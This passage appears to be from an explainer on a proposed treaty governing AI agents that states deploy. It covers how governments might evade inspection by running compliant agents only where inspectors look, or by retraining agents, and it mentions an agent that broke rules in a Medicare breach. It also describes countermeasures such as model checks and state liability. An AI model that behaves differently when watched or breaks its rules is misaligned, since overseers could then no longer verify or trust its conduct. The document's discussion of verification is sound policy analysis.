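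A government that wanted to cheat could run obedient agents where inspectors looked and ordinary ones elsewhere. It might also retrain an agent or exploit a gap in the treaty's wording. An agent might also fail to follow the rules, as OpenAI's did in the Medicare breach.

Inspectors could answer part of this by checking which model a facility was running, a narrower task than reading its work. The proposal also suggests special rules of interpretation or a tribunal to settle what the treaty means. It would hold governments legally responsible for their AI agents' actions, which would make it harder to blame a breach on the software. But it covers only agents that states deploy and leaves private companies' agents for later work.
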